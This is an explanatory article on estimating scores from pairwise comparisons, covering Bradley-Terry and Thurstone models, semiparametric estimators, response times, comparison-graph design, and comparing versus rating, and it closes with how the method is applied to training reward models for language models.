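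| Comparison | Frequency | If the scores are 1.5, 1 and 0 | If the scores are 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 98% | Gap 0.5, noise 0.25 | Gap 2, noise 1 |
| b over c | 84% | Gap 1, noise 1 | Gap 1, noise 1 |
| a over c | 93% | Gap 1.5, noise 1 | Gap 3, noise 2 |

Both explanations also satisfy He and Natenzon's rule that the noise scale for a and c cannot exceed the sum of the noise scales for the other two pairs. Both put the three answers in the same order, but they differ in which of the two smaller gaps is larger. To choose between them, the researcher would need a separate measure of how hard each comparison is, such as the one Shubatt and Yang calculate from the features.

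*Time will tell* cites a 2000 study in which David Buschena and David Zilberman analyzed the same data in two ways. They found that the data supported alternatives to expected utility theory if they assumed equal noise, but that no alternative improved on expected utility once they let the noise vary.

### What survives when the noise distribution is unknown

Even if the researcher doesn't know F and it may differ from pair to pair, choice frequencies identify which of two scores is higher, as long as the noise is above zero as often as below (a median of zero). Under that condition, the alternative with the higher score wins more than half the time.

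Even when the noise averages zero, the option with the lower score can be chosen more often. Suppose the short answer is better than the list by 0.2. In seven readings out of ten, the list looks thorough and the reader overrates it by 0.5. In the other three, the reader loses patience and underrates it by 1.17. These errors cancel on average, but the list still wins 70% of the time. *Time will tell* points out that such lopsided noise arises naturally in some models, for instance when the parameters describing a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next.

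Choice frequencies reveal more about the scores when the alternatives have measured features and the score is a weighted sum of those features. A researcher can gradually change one feature until choices split evenly. If the noise has a median of zero, the two scores are equal at that point, so the gain on one feature offsets the loss on another. Mosteller and Nogee found their points of indifference this way.

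The economist Charles Manski developed a general method of this kind in 1975, called the maximum score estimator. The "score" in its name is the number of choices that a set of weights predicts correctly, and the method picks the weights that predict the most. Suppose someone with a phone plan gets six offers to switch. Each offer raises the price of data by 50 cents per gigabyte and lowers the monthly fee by a different amount:

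| Saving on the monthly fee | $2 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $8 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

If the higher data price is as bad for this person as losing $7 a month, they should accept the last two offers and refuse the rest. This prediction matches five of the six choices. Any figure between $6 and $8 does equally well, and every figure outside that range gets at least two choices wrong, so the estimate is the whole range, which further offers would narrow. The method counts the acceptance at $4 as one mistake, regardless of how much noise caused it.

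Because Manski's method uses only the median of the noise, it works even if some comparisons are much noisier than others. However, it is less precise than most methods. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, instead of the four times as many that most methods need.

Score gaps can also be measured in units of a feature instead of the noise scale. Suppose each of the answers about bread had a price, and each dollar off the price added 0.1 to an answer's score. Choices between the two similar answers would split evenly if the worse one were $5 cheaper, while the two dissimilar answers would need a $10 difference. Measured in dollars, the dissimilar pair correctly has the larger gap, even though the better answer won less often in that pair. This method requires a dollar to be worth the same in both comparisons.

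In 1987 the economist Aaron Han proposed an alternative, the maximum rank correlation estimator, which compares pairs of choices. Suppose a person accepts an offer that saves $6 a month and costs 40 cents more per gigabyte, but refuses one that saves $7 and costs 60 cents more. If each extra 10 cents per gigabyte is as bad as losing w dollars a month, the gap in favor of switching is 6 − 4w for the accepted offer and 7 − 6w for the refused one. The accepted offer has the larger gap if w is above 0.5, so this pair supports a w above 0.5. Han's estimator picks the weights that agree with the most pairs.

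Han's estimator works with any increasing link function. The noise need not have a median of zero, so the estimator still works if the option shown first gets a constant bonus. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, which is faster than with Manski's method. But the link function must be the same for every comparison. If the noise scale differs between pairs, the estimator can be wrong in the same way as a fit that assumes equal noise.

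Both methods estimate weights on measured features, and a sports team or a written answer also has qualities that nobody has measured. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, therefore give each alternative its own score as well. In their model,

P(a chosen over b) = F(s(a) − s(b) + weighted features of the comparison)

where F can be any symmetric link function. A feature of the comparison might be which team plays at home, or how much better one team did last season. To settle the zero and the unit, they set one alternative's score to 0 and the weight on one continuously varying feature to 1.

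As that feature increases, a's win rate over b follows an S-shaped curve. Every pair has the same curve, shifted sideways by its gap, so the shift measures the gap in units of the feature. Song and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of alternatives grows, even if the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed.

The feature has to vary widely enough to outweigh any combination of gap and noise, and it must also take values in the range where contests are close. In a toy example from Song and colleagues, the gap is 1, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the feature is always either between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2. The feature alone then determines the result of every contest, and any gap between 0 and 1 would produce the same results. If the feature can take every value from −5 to 5, some contests are close and the gap is identified. Written answers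 have no obvious feature of this kind, though a small payment for choosing one of them might work.

It matters which pairs people compare, as well as how many. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of features. It shows that a learner who can't choose the pairs can become good at predicting further choices without recovering the weights, even if people make no errors. For example, if one phone plan in each pair is cheaper on every fee, any set of positive weights predicts every choice. With Bradley-Terry noise, the same pairs would help reveal the weights, because the cheaper plan's win rate would depend on the size of its advantage. A learner who can choose the pairs can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

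### What response times add

The main result of *Time will tell*, by the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, is that response times can make up for not knowing the noise distribution. The felt difference on one occasion is the gap plus the noise. The economists assume that a larger felt difference, in either direction, leads to a faster choice, but they don't need to know how much faster. This assumption fits the evidence-accumulation model, in which close choices take longer.

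Let p be the probability that a person chooses a over b. Let G_a(t) be the share of their choices of a that take no longer than t, and G_b(t) the same share for b. If

G_b(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · G_a(t) for every time t,

then a's score is at least as high as b's, for any noise that averages zero. If we multiply both sides by 1 − p, the condition becomes easier to read. It requires that, whatever deadline we pick, the person has chosen a at least as often as b among the choices made by then.

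Fast choices come from large felt differences. If a leads at every deadline, felt differences above any given size favor a at least as often as they favor b, so the average felt difference cannot be negative. Because the noise averages zero, that average equals the gap between the scores, so the gap cannot be negative either.

In the example where the list wins 70% of the time despite being worse, the readers who choose it feel a difference of only 0.3, so they choose slowly. The readers who lose patience feel a difference of 1.37 and quickly pick the short answer. At an early deadline the short answer is ahead, so the condition fails and the researcher draws no conclusion. If the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the better alternative, so requiring it doesn't rule out any correct conclusions. The condition also holds for data from standard drift-diffusion models.

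If the researcher can assume symmetric noise, response times also measure the strength of a preference. Suppose a has the higher score and is chosen in a share p of trials. In the other 1 − p, the felt difference is below zero and b wins. By symmetry, the felt difference is above twice the gap between the scores in an equal share of trials, and these are the fastest choices of a. The response time that separates them from the slower choices of a is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for a. A choice that takes exactly this long has a felt difference of twice the gap, so a shorter time at this percentile means a larger gap. A shorter mean or median time does not necessarily mean a larger gap.

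Unlike win rates, this measure doesn't require equal noise. For the two similar answers, with a 98% win rate, the right percentile is about the 2nd, where the felt difference is 1. For the dissimilar answers, with an 84% win rate, it is about the 19th, where the felt difference is 2. If felt differences translate into times in the same way for both pairs, the researcher will find a shorter time for the dissimilar pair and correctly infer that it has the larger gap.

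That last assumption is hard to meet when people read text. A long answer takes longer to read however clear the choice is, and some people read faster than others. *Time will tell* shows that the main condition still works if response times contain independent noise, but not if something systematically reverses the link between strength of preference and speed.

### Stated strength, lotteries and ratings

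*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times more cautiously. It uses only their order, from fastest to slowest, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those judged by a single annotator. It then fits scores so that faster choices tend to have larger gaps. For example, if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B must score higher than C, even if nobody has compared the two. Under reasonable assumptions, such rankings can identify the scores up to the choice of zero and unit. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry fit with 61% to 83% as much data.

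Other signals of strength can replace response times, including a person's own statement that one answer is "much better". But such a statement could express either how large the difference is or how certain the person is. Someone comparing two nearly identical answers may be certain which one is better but think the difference hardly matters. If they report their certainty, the similar pair will again seem to have the larger gap. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement among annotators as a signal in their language-model experiments, but agreement has the same weakness because it is itself a choice frequency.

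Choices between lotteries measure strength of preference without relying on the size of the noise. We can set the best answer's score to 1 and the worst answer's to 0, then offer the person a choice between a middling answer for certain and a lottery that gives the best answer with probability q and the worst otherwise. If their choices split evenly at q = 0.7, the middling answer has a score of 0.7. Skalse and colleagues use a result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to show that preferences among all such lotteries determine the total reward of each sequence, up to the choice of zero and unit, even if the person makes no errors.

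This kind of strength matters for decisions under risk. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Ranking the three outcomes isn't enough to decide which action to take. But lottery choices also depend on how people feel about risk. Someone who dislikes gambling will insist on a high q, which gives the middling answer a high score even if they think it is only slightly better than the worst.

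Davidson and Marschak propose a way to check whether lotteries and choice frequencies measure the same thing. They use a wager that gives a or b depending on an event the person considers as likely to happen as not. The person shows this by choosing the wager as often as the same wager with the prizes swapped. If the two measures agree, the wager's score is halfway between the scores of a and b, so the person should choose a over the wager as often as the wager over b.

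None of these methods shows whether the alternatives are good or bad overall. To learn this, a researcher can ask for ratings. We can think of a thumbs-up as a noisy comparison between an answer and the rater's standard, and that standard provides a natural zero for the scores. If every answer improved by the same amount, comparisons between them would not change, but more of them would get a thumbs-up.

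*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines thumbs-up ratings with comparisons to pick the best few of many candidates. Ratings are an efficient way to separate good candidates from bad ones early on, and comparisons are better at separating close contenders later. The two kinds of data also interact, so if A has beaten B, B has beaten C and C has beaten D, a new rating of B also changes the estimates for A, C and D. However, a thumbs-up may mean different things to different people.

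Goldberger and Rudi also describe a mistake they first made themselves. Ratings reveal the average level of the scores, which makes every candidate's estimated score more precise. But knowing the average does not help identify the best candidates, so an algorithm that rewards any gain in precision will collect too many ratings.

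## Estimating the scores from a finite set of comparisons

With a limited number of comparisons, the share of wins in each pair is only an estimate of the choice probability. If the true probability is 75%, the share in 100 comparisons will typically be off by about four percentage points. Because of these errors, the shares from different pairs rarely fit one set of scores exactly, and many pairs may have no comparisons. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Unlike the maximum score and maximum rank correlation estimators, it requires a known link function.

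### Finding the best-fitting scores

If a beats b in one comparison, the model gives that result a probability of F(s(a) − s(b)). For independent comparisons, the probability of all the results together is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is a sum:

log-likelihood = sum of ln F(s(winner) − s(loser)) over all comparisons

With logistic noise, the slope of ln F(x) is 1 − F(x), which falls as x increases, so ln F(x) is concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere. The log-likelihood is a sum of these terms, each evaluated at a difference between two scores, so it is also concave in the scores. It therefore has no lower peaks where an uphill search could get stuck. The same is true with normal noise.

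Adding a lapse rate removes this guarantee. If people answer at random 10% of the time, no result has a probability below 5%, so each curve levels off on the left. An increasing curve that levels off on the left can't be concave. The log-likelihood may then have several peaks, and the estimated scores can depend on where the search starts.

To locate the top with logistic noise, suppose we raise s(a) slightly. Each comparison that a won raises the log-likelihood at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the fitted probability that a wins. Each comparison that a lost lowers it at a rate of p. Adding these up gives

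slope with respect to s(a) = (wins of a) − (sum of p over all of a's comparisons)

The last term is the expected number of wins for a under the model. At the maximum, every slope is zero, so each alternative's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its observed number.

Once we know how often each pair met, the Bradley-Terry estimates depend only on each alternative's total wins. Beating a strong opponent and losing to a weak one counts the same as losing to the strong one and beating the weak one. If every pair met equally often, the fitted scores rank the alternatives in the same order as their wins. With normal noise, results between unequal alternatives get somewhat more weight, so the wins expected under the fitted model usually match the actual wins only approximately.

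The condition also gives a way to calculate the scores. In terms of strengths, it is

π(a) = (wins of a) / (sum over opponents b of n(a,b) / (π(a) + π(b)))

where n(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b. Zermelo's method starts with arbitrary strengths, uses the right-hand side to calculate new ones, and repeats this until they stop changing. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a different iteration that reaches the same maximum and was faster on every dataset in its tests. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) applies a similar scheme to contests with more than two participants, and reports that it is roughly 5 to 400 times faster than Zermelo's.

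*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) also describes a method that doesn't use the likelihood. It uses a random walk from answer to answer. At each step, we pick an opponent at random and move to it with the probability that it beats the current answer. In the long run, the share of time we spend at each answer is proportional to its strength, because those shares make moves from a to b and from b to a equally frequent.

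### Three answers and 300 comparisons

Suppose people compare each pair of three answers, a, b and c, 100 times. Answer a beats b 75 times, b beats c 75 times, and a beats c 80 times. As before, with logistic noise, the two 75% results predict that a beats c 90% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly.

Item a has 155 wins, b has 100 and c has 45. Since b won half of its 200 comparisons, its fitted score must be halfway between the other two. If g is the gap between neighboring scores, matching a's 155 wins requires 100·F(g) + 100·F(2g) = 155, which gives g = 0.86.

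| Comparison | Observed wins | Fitted wins | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75 | 70.2 | +4.8 |
| b over c | 75 | 70.2 | +4.8 |
| a over c | 80 | 84.8 | −4.8 |

The residuals (observed minus fitted wins) all have the same size because each alternative's fitted total must match its observed total. If a has 4.8 more wins over b than expected, it must have 4.8 fewer over c. With three alternatives and equal numbers of comparisons, any misfit therefore forms a cycle. Here a does better than expected against b, b against c, and c against a.

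We can judge whether chance could explain this by dividing each squared residual by its variance, 100·p(1 − p), and adding the results. The sum is 3.9. If the model were correct, a sum at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. The same percentages from 1,000 comparisons per pair would give 39, which is almost impossible by chance.

The residuals don't show which assumption failed. The model would fit the data perfectly if the noise scale were 1.6 times as large for a against c. It would also fit perfectly if neighboring gaps were 2.3 and people answered at random 39% of the time, although so much inattention seems unlikely. When the model doesn't fit, the estimates also depend on the method. The random walk gives gaps of 0.93 and 0.72 for these data, instead of 0.86 for both.

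### When there is no finite estimate

The probability that a wins all ten of its comparisons with b is F(gap)¹⁰. With logistic noise, that is 61% for a gap of 3, 94% for a gap of 5 and 99.95% for a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits this result better, so the log-likelihood has no maximum and the estimated gap is infinite. This problem is common in small datasets, since a will win all ten comparisons 61% of the time even if the true gap is only 3.

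The same thing can happen when every alternative has both won and lost. Suppose a and b have each beaten the other, and so have c and d, but a and b have won every comparison with c and d. Raising the scores of a and b by the same amount always improves the fit.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits L. R. Ford Jr. with proving in 1957 that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if, for every division of the alternatives into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from any alternative to any other.

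Han and colleagues study how many pairs people must compare when each pair of m alternatives has the same chance of being in the data. If that chance is below about ln(m)/m, some alternatives will probably have no connection to the rest. For 1,000 alternatives this threshold is about 0.7%, or about seven opponents for each alternative. Their proof that every estimated score approaches the true one requires a chance of order (ln m)³/m. They call this near-optimal because the two thresholds differ only by a logarithmic factor, but for 1,000 alternatives that factor is about 48, ignoring constants.

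The usual fix is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which scores are plausible. If we assume the scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, we subtract s²/(2τ²) from the log-likelihood for each alternative, where s is its score. This penalty eventually outweighs any improvement in fit from moving the scores further apart, so a finite maximum always exists.

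Another prior is equivalent to giving every alternative one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent with a score of 0. With logistic noise, the probability of these two results is F(s)·(1 − F(s)), which is the density of the logistic distribution, so this prior is a logistic distribution on each score.

The choice of prior matters most when the data are least informative. For ten wins out of ten, a normal prior with τ = 1 gives a gap of 2.1, τ = 2 gives 3.2, and the imaginary opponent gives 2.8. The data show only that the gap is probably large. A fully Bayesian analysis would make this uncertainty clearer by giving a range of plausible scores instead of a single best estimate. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) provides algorithms for this.

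### How much one comparison reveals

The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its maximum, the more precisely the data determine the scores. With logistic noise, if the first item wins with probability p, the slope of a single comparison's log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. Both slopes fall at the rate p(1 − p) as the gap increases, so one comparison carries p(1 − p) of information whichever item wins. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

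| Gap | Chance that the better one wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

Someone who wants to place a new answer on an existing scale should therefore compare it mainly with answers of about the same quality. Using an answer whose score differs by 3 takes more than five times as many comparisons for the same precision as using one with an equal score. Comparing equal answers gives the smallest absolute error, although the error as a percentage of the gap is smallest at the 92% win rate mentioned earlier.

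Measuring a large gap indirectly can even be more precise. Suppose a and c are 4 apart and b is halfway between them. With 1,000 direct comparisons of a and c, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.24. With 500 comparisons of a and b and 500 of b and c, it is 0.20. For a gap of 3, direct comparison is slightly more precise. The indirect estimate assumes that the gaps add up, and the residuals in the three-answer example suggest that they might not.

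Direct and indirect evidence combine like electrical conductors, with information as the conductance. In the three-answer fit, the 100 comparisons of a with b provide information of 20.9 about the gap between their scores. The route through c is two conductors in series, 12.9 and 20.9, which together provide 8.0. Adding the direct and indirect information gives 28.9, so the standard error of the gap is 0.19, compared with 0.22 from the direct comparisons alone.

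Han, Tang and Xu (2024), in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models*, prove that when there are many alternatives, the error in a single score is approximately normal, with a variance of 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over that alternative's comparisons. An alternative with 100 comparisons against roughly equal opponents has a standard error of 0.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4. The theorem also covers ties, graded answers and normal noise, each with its own formula for the information, and it allows some alternatives to have more comparisons than others. It holds in the limit as the number of alternatives grows, so it doesn't guarantee accurate intervals in a small study.

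### Which pairs to compare

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) work out how the error depends on the number of alternatives m, the number of comparisons n, and the choice of pairs. They represent the pairs as a comparison graph, in which each alternative is a point and a line joins any two that people compare. For a known link function and scores within a fixed range, the best achievable total squared error is proportional to m²/n, so the average per alternative is proportional to m/n. Twice as many alternatives therefore require twice as many comparisons for the same average accuracy.

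| Comparison graph | How the total squared error grows |
|---|---|
| Every pair | m²/n |
| One reference alternative against all others (star) | m²/n |
| Every alternative in one group against every one in another | m²/n |
| A few well-spread opponents for each alternative (expander) | m²/n |
| Each alternative against the next in a line (path) | Between m³/n and m⁴/n |
| The same with the ends joined (cycle) | Between m³/n and m⁴/n |
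| Two groups with a single pair linking them (barbell) | Between m³/n and m⁴/n |

Suppose there are 101 alternatives of about equal quality and 10,000 comparisons. If the comparisons form a path, each of the 100 links gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated score gap across each link has a standard error of 0.2. The errors accumulate along the path, so the estimated gap between the two ends has a standard error of 2. If the comparisons form a star, any two outer alternatives are only two links apart, and the standard error for their gap is 0.28.

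In a barbell graph, a single pair joins two groups of items. With 50 items in each group and 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the graph's 2,451 pairs, only about four comparisons link the groups. We could estimate the scores well within each group and still have a standard error of 1 for the difference between the groups.

Comparing every pair requires at least m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for 1,000 alternatives. An expander achieves the same growth rate with a fixed number of opponents per alternative, so Shah and colleagues recommend it when fewer comparisons can be made. They tested five graphs on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where people compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Comparing every pair generally gave the smallest errors and the path gave the largest, as the theory predicts.

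These rates describe how the error grows and leave out the constants, which depend on how widely the scores are spread. A star is a poor choice if nearly every alternative beats the reference, because those comparisons contain little information.

### Ranking without a link function

Many studies need only a ranking or the best few candidates. Heckel, Shah and colleagues asked how many comparisons are saved in finding these by assuming the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model (*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, 2016). They rank each alternative by its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Under either model, this gives the same order as the scores, but the ranking makes sense even if no scores exist.

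One algorithm compares each undecided alternative with random opponents and tracks the alternative's share of wins. It stops testing an alternative once that share is clearly above or below the cutoff, given the margin of error. The number of comparisons an alternative needs is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between its win rate and the nearest win rate across the cutoff.

Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the exact link function can reduce the total number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no choice probability is close to 0 or 1. If choices are nearly deterministic, the reduction can be large. With no noise, ranking is sorting, and finding the best of m alternatives takes on the order of m·ln(m) comparisons with a sorting method and m²·ln(m) with Heckel and colleagues' method.

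They also simulated a search for the best of ten alternatives. Their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two others whose guarantees hold under the Bradley-Terry model, except when some choice probabilities were very close to 1. When they replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the other two algorithms often picked the wrong winner, while theirs remained reliable. This test was hard on the other two because random probabilities can violate transitivity. Still, someone who only needs a ranking gains little from assuming a link function and takes on some risk. Measuring the gaps between scores does require a link function or some other source of information about strength.

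Choosing pairs during the study, based on the results so far, can save many more comparisons. Suppose we want to find the best of 100 alternatives whose win rates are evenly spaced. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a plan fixed in advance needs about 100/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the distance between the top two win rates. An adaptive method needs about 2.6/Δ², because it quickly drops the weak alternatives and uses most of its comparisons on the strongest.

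Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume a known link function and seek the best k candidates with the fewest comparisons. They describe the problem as a game in which one player divides the comparisons among all pairs, and an adversary looks for the pair, with one candidate inside the top k and one outside it, that would be easiest to misorder from the resulting data. With 20 candidates and a top 5, there are 75 such pairs. The algorithm learns the best division of comparisons as results come in.

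As the permitted chance of error δ approaches zero, the number of comparisons the algorithm needs matches the theoretical minimum, including the constants. This minimum is proportional to ln(1/δ). For two alternatives with a choice probability of 75%, it is about 35 comparisons when δ is 1% and 70 when δ is 0.01%. The guarantee holds only in this limit and only if the link function is correct.

### Comparing or rating

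Researchers could also ask people to rate each alternative with a number. A rating seems to contain more information, since we can turn two ratings into a comparison but not the reverse. This argument assumes that people make the same errors in both tasks. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested that assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven experiments on Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, randomly assigned to compare items or to give numerical answers.

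To compare the two groups directly, the researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Five tasks had correct answers, but for taglines and search results, "error" means how often people disagreed. The researchers revised several figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, so the table gives both versions of the errors and takes the median times for the whole task from the revision.

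| Task | Error comparing / rating, 2014 | Error comparing / rating, revised | Time comparing / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
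| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

Comparing was faster than rating in every task and more accurate in nearly all of them, though some of the differences are small. In the revised figures, ratings of taglines were slightly more consistent than comparisons. Comparing may have been faster partly because the comparison group saw the questions in pairs and so gave fewer answers.

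Comparisons can have a lower error rate and still be the worse choice, because each one gives only a single bit of information. Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared error is proportional to m/n for both methods. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy the two kinds of judgment are and how widely the scores are spread, not on the number of alternatives or judgments. Their theorem doesn't determine the threshold at which one method becomes better than the other, because the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

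We can calculate the threshold in a simple case. Suppose the noise is normal, there are many alternatives, and their scores are close together compared with the noise. If σr is the standard deviation of the error in a rating and σc is the noise scale in a comparison, the average squared errors are

ratings: σr² · m/n

comparisons: about 0.79 · σc² · m/n

Comparisons are better than ratings if σc is below 1.13·σr. If people compared two answers by privately rating each and subtracting, with independent errors, σc would be 1.41·σr and ratings would be better. So comparisons are better if they are at least 20% less noisy than subtracting two ratings. The noise must be lower still if the scores are far apart, because comparisons give little information when people nearly always choose the same answer. This calculation leaves out a further disadvantage of ratings, which is that some people rate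 everything higher than others do.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three of the tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen people per method, and repeated this 100 times. The average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with ratings for city distances, 0.44 and 0.51 for piano notes, and 0.36 and 0.35 for spelling mistakes. Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking than ratings in all three tasks.

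The result for city distances is uncertain because the revised error rate and the correlation are hard to reconcile. In the 2014 figures, the ranking from ratings got 46% of pairs wrong and had a correlation of only 0.085 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The later paper changed the error rate to 20% but left the correlation the same. An error rate of 46% would give a correlation of about 0.08, but 20% would give about 0.6.

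## Use in training reward models

AI developers also estimate scores from comparisons, but they need scores for answers that nobody has compared yet. So they replace the list of scores with a reward model, which calculates a score r for any answer from the question and the answer's text.

The procedure has three steps. Developers first take a question (the prompt), have a language model write two answers, and ask a person to choose one. They then adjust the reward model to minimize the average of

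loss = −ln F(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the comparisons. F is the logistic function, which AI papers usually write as σ. This loss is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the likelihood. Finally, developers train a language model, called the policy, by having it write answers, scoring them with r, and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

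As in any Bradley-Terry fit, each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the fitted probability of the choice the person made. Choices that contradict the current scores therefore have the most influence, whether the scores are wrong or the person made a mistake.

### One comparison per pair

Leaderboards that rank chatbots compare each one thousands of times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite one with 130 models and an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, people typically compare each answer only once. If every answer had its own freely adjustable score, the comparison graph would consist of thousands of separate pairs, and the estimated gap between the two scores in each pair would be infinite,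 because one answer would have won the pair's only comparison.

A reward model generalizes across similar answers, so it doesn't need repeated comparisons of the same pair. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers once each, with every pair about a different household problem. One answer in each pair gives a single likely cause and the other lists nine, and the short answer wins 700 times. A reward model that distinguishes answers only by whether they are lists will fit a score gap of ln(700/300), or about 0.85. It would fit the same gap if one person had compared a single pair 1,000 times and chosen the short answer 700 times.

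Suppose the short answer always wins when the problem is simple and always loses when it is complicated. A reward model that can distinguish simple problems from complicated ones will fit large score gaps in opposite directions for the two kinds. A model without this ability would fit the same variation as noise, so the noise scale depends partly on the reward model, just as it can depend on which features an analyst records.

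If the score is a weighted sum of features, the method reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, which statisticians have used for sports teams since the 1970s. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's fitted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, if the true scores vary smoothly with the features. The error in the gap between two scores is roughly the error in the choice probability p divided by p(1 − p), so the estimated gap is least reliable when one answer nearly always wins.

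Pairs can also be too similar. A reward model can learn how much a feature matters only if people compare answers that differ on it. With logistic noise, the information a comparison gives about the feature's weight is p(1 − p)·d², where p is the probability that the better answer wins and d is the difference on that feature. The information is again highest when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, reward models often learned little when the two answers to each prompt were of similar, middling quality.

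Comparing answers to different prompts fixed this problem and improved the reward models in general. However, another reward model supplied the labels in these simulations, which could compare a poem with an explanation of tax law as easily as two poems. People would probably find the mixed comparison much harder, as with the bicycle and the pony, so the advantage may be smaller with human annotators.

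### How often annotators agree

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the network predicted for its steps. If a contractor called the clips equally good, each clip got half a vote. The researchers dropped the pair if the contractor said the clips could not be compared.

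Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time (a lapse rate of 0.1), because human raters make some errors however large the difference between the two scores is.

Later work applied the method to text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and used the loss without a lapse rate. Their reward model was a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests, with 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the answers of the paper's largest model to those of the original GPT-3.

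The contractors in the later study ranked several answers to each prompt instead of judging separate pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, but these can never be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Rankings would therefore hide any circular preferences the contractors had.

Two later studies also measured agreement on answers to instructions. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) had two people judge each of 119 examples and gave half a point when only one called a tie. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgments per pair from a group of 16 annotators, who had each passed a test on easy pairs. The table also includes the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026).

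| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | Annotators with each other | 67% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| *HREF* | Each annotator with the others | 67% (60–74% by type of task) |
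| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people after three days | 68% |

People in the retest repeated their own earlier choices about as often as different people agreed with each other in the other studies. This suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators is noise rather than a difference in taste. The evidence is weak, since the tasks differed and the retest had only 75 comparisons.

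A reward model can predict annotators' choices more accurately than annotators agree with each other, because each annotator's choices are noisy. For the same reason, knowing the higher-scoring answer predicts a person's choices better than their own earlier choices do. For the 67% agreement on news summaries, the best possible accuracy is 79% if all pairs are equally hard. It is only 67% if people are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, because no model can predict random choices better than chance.

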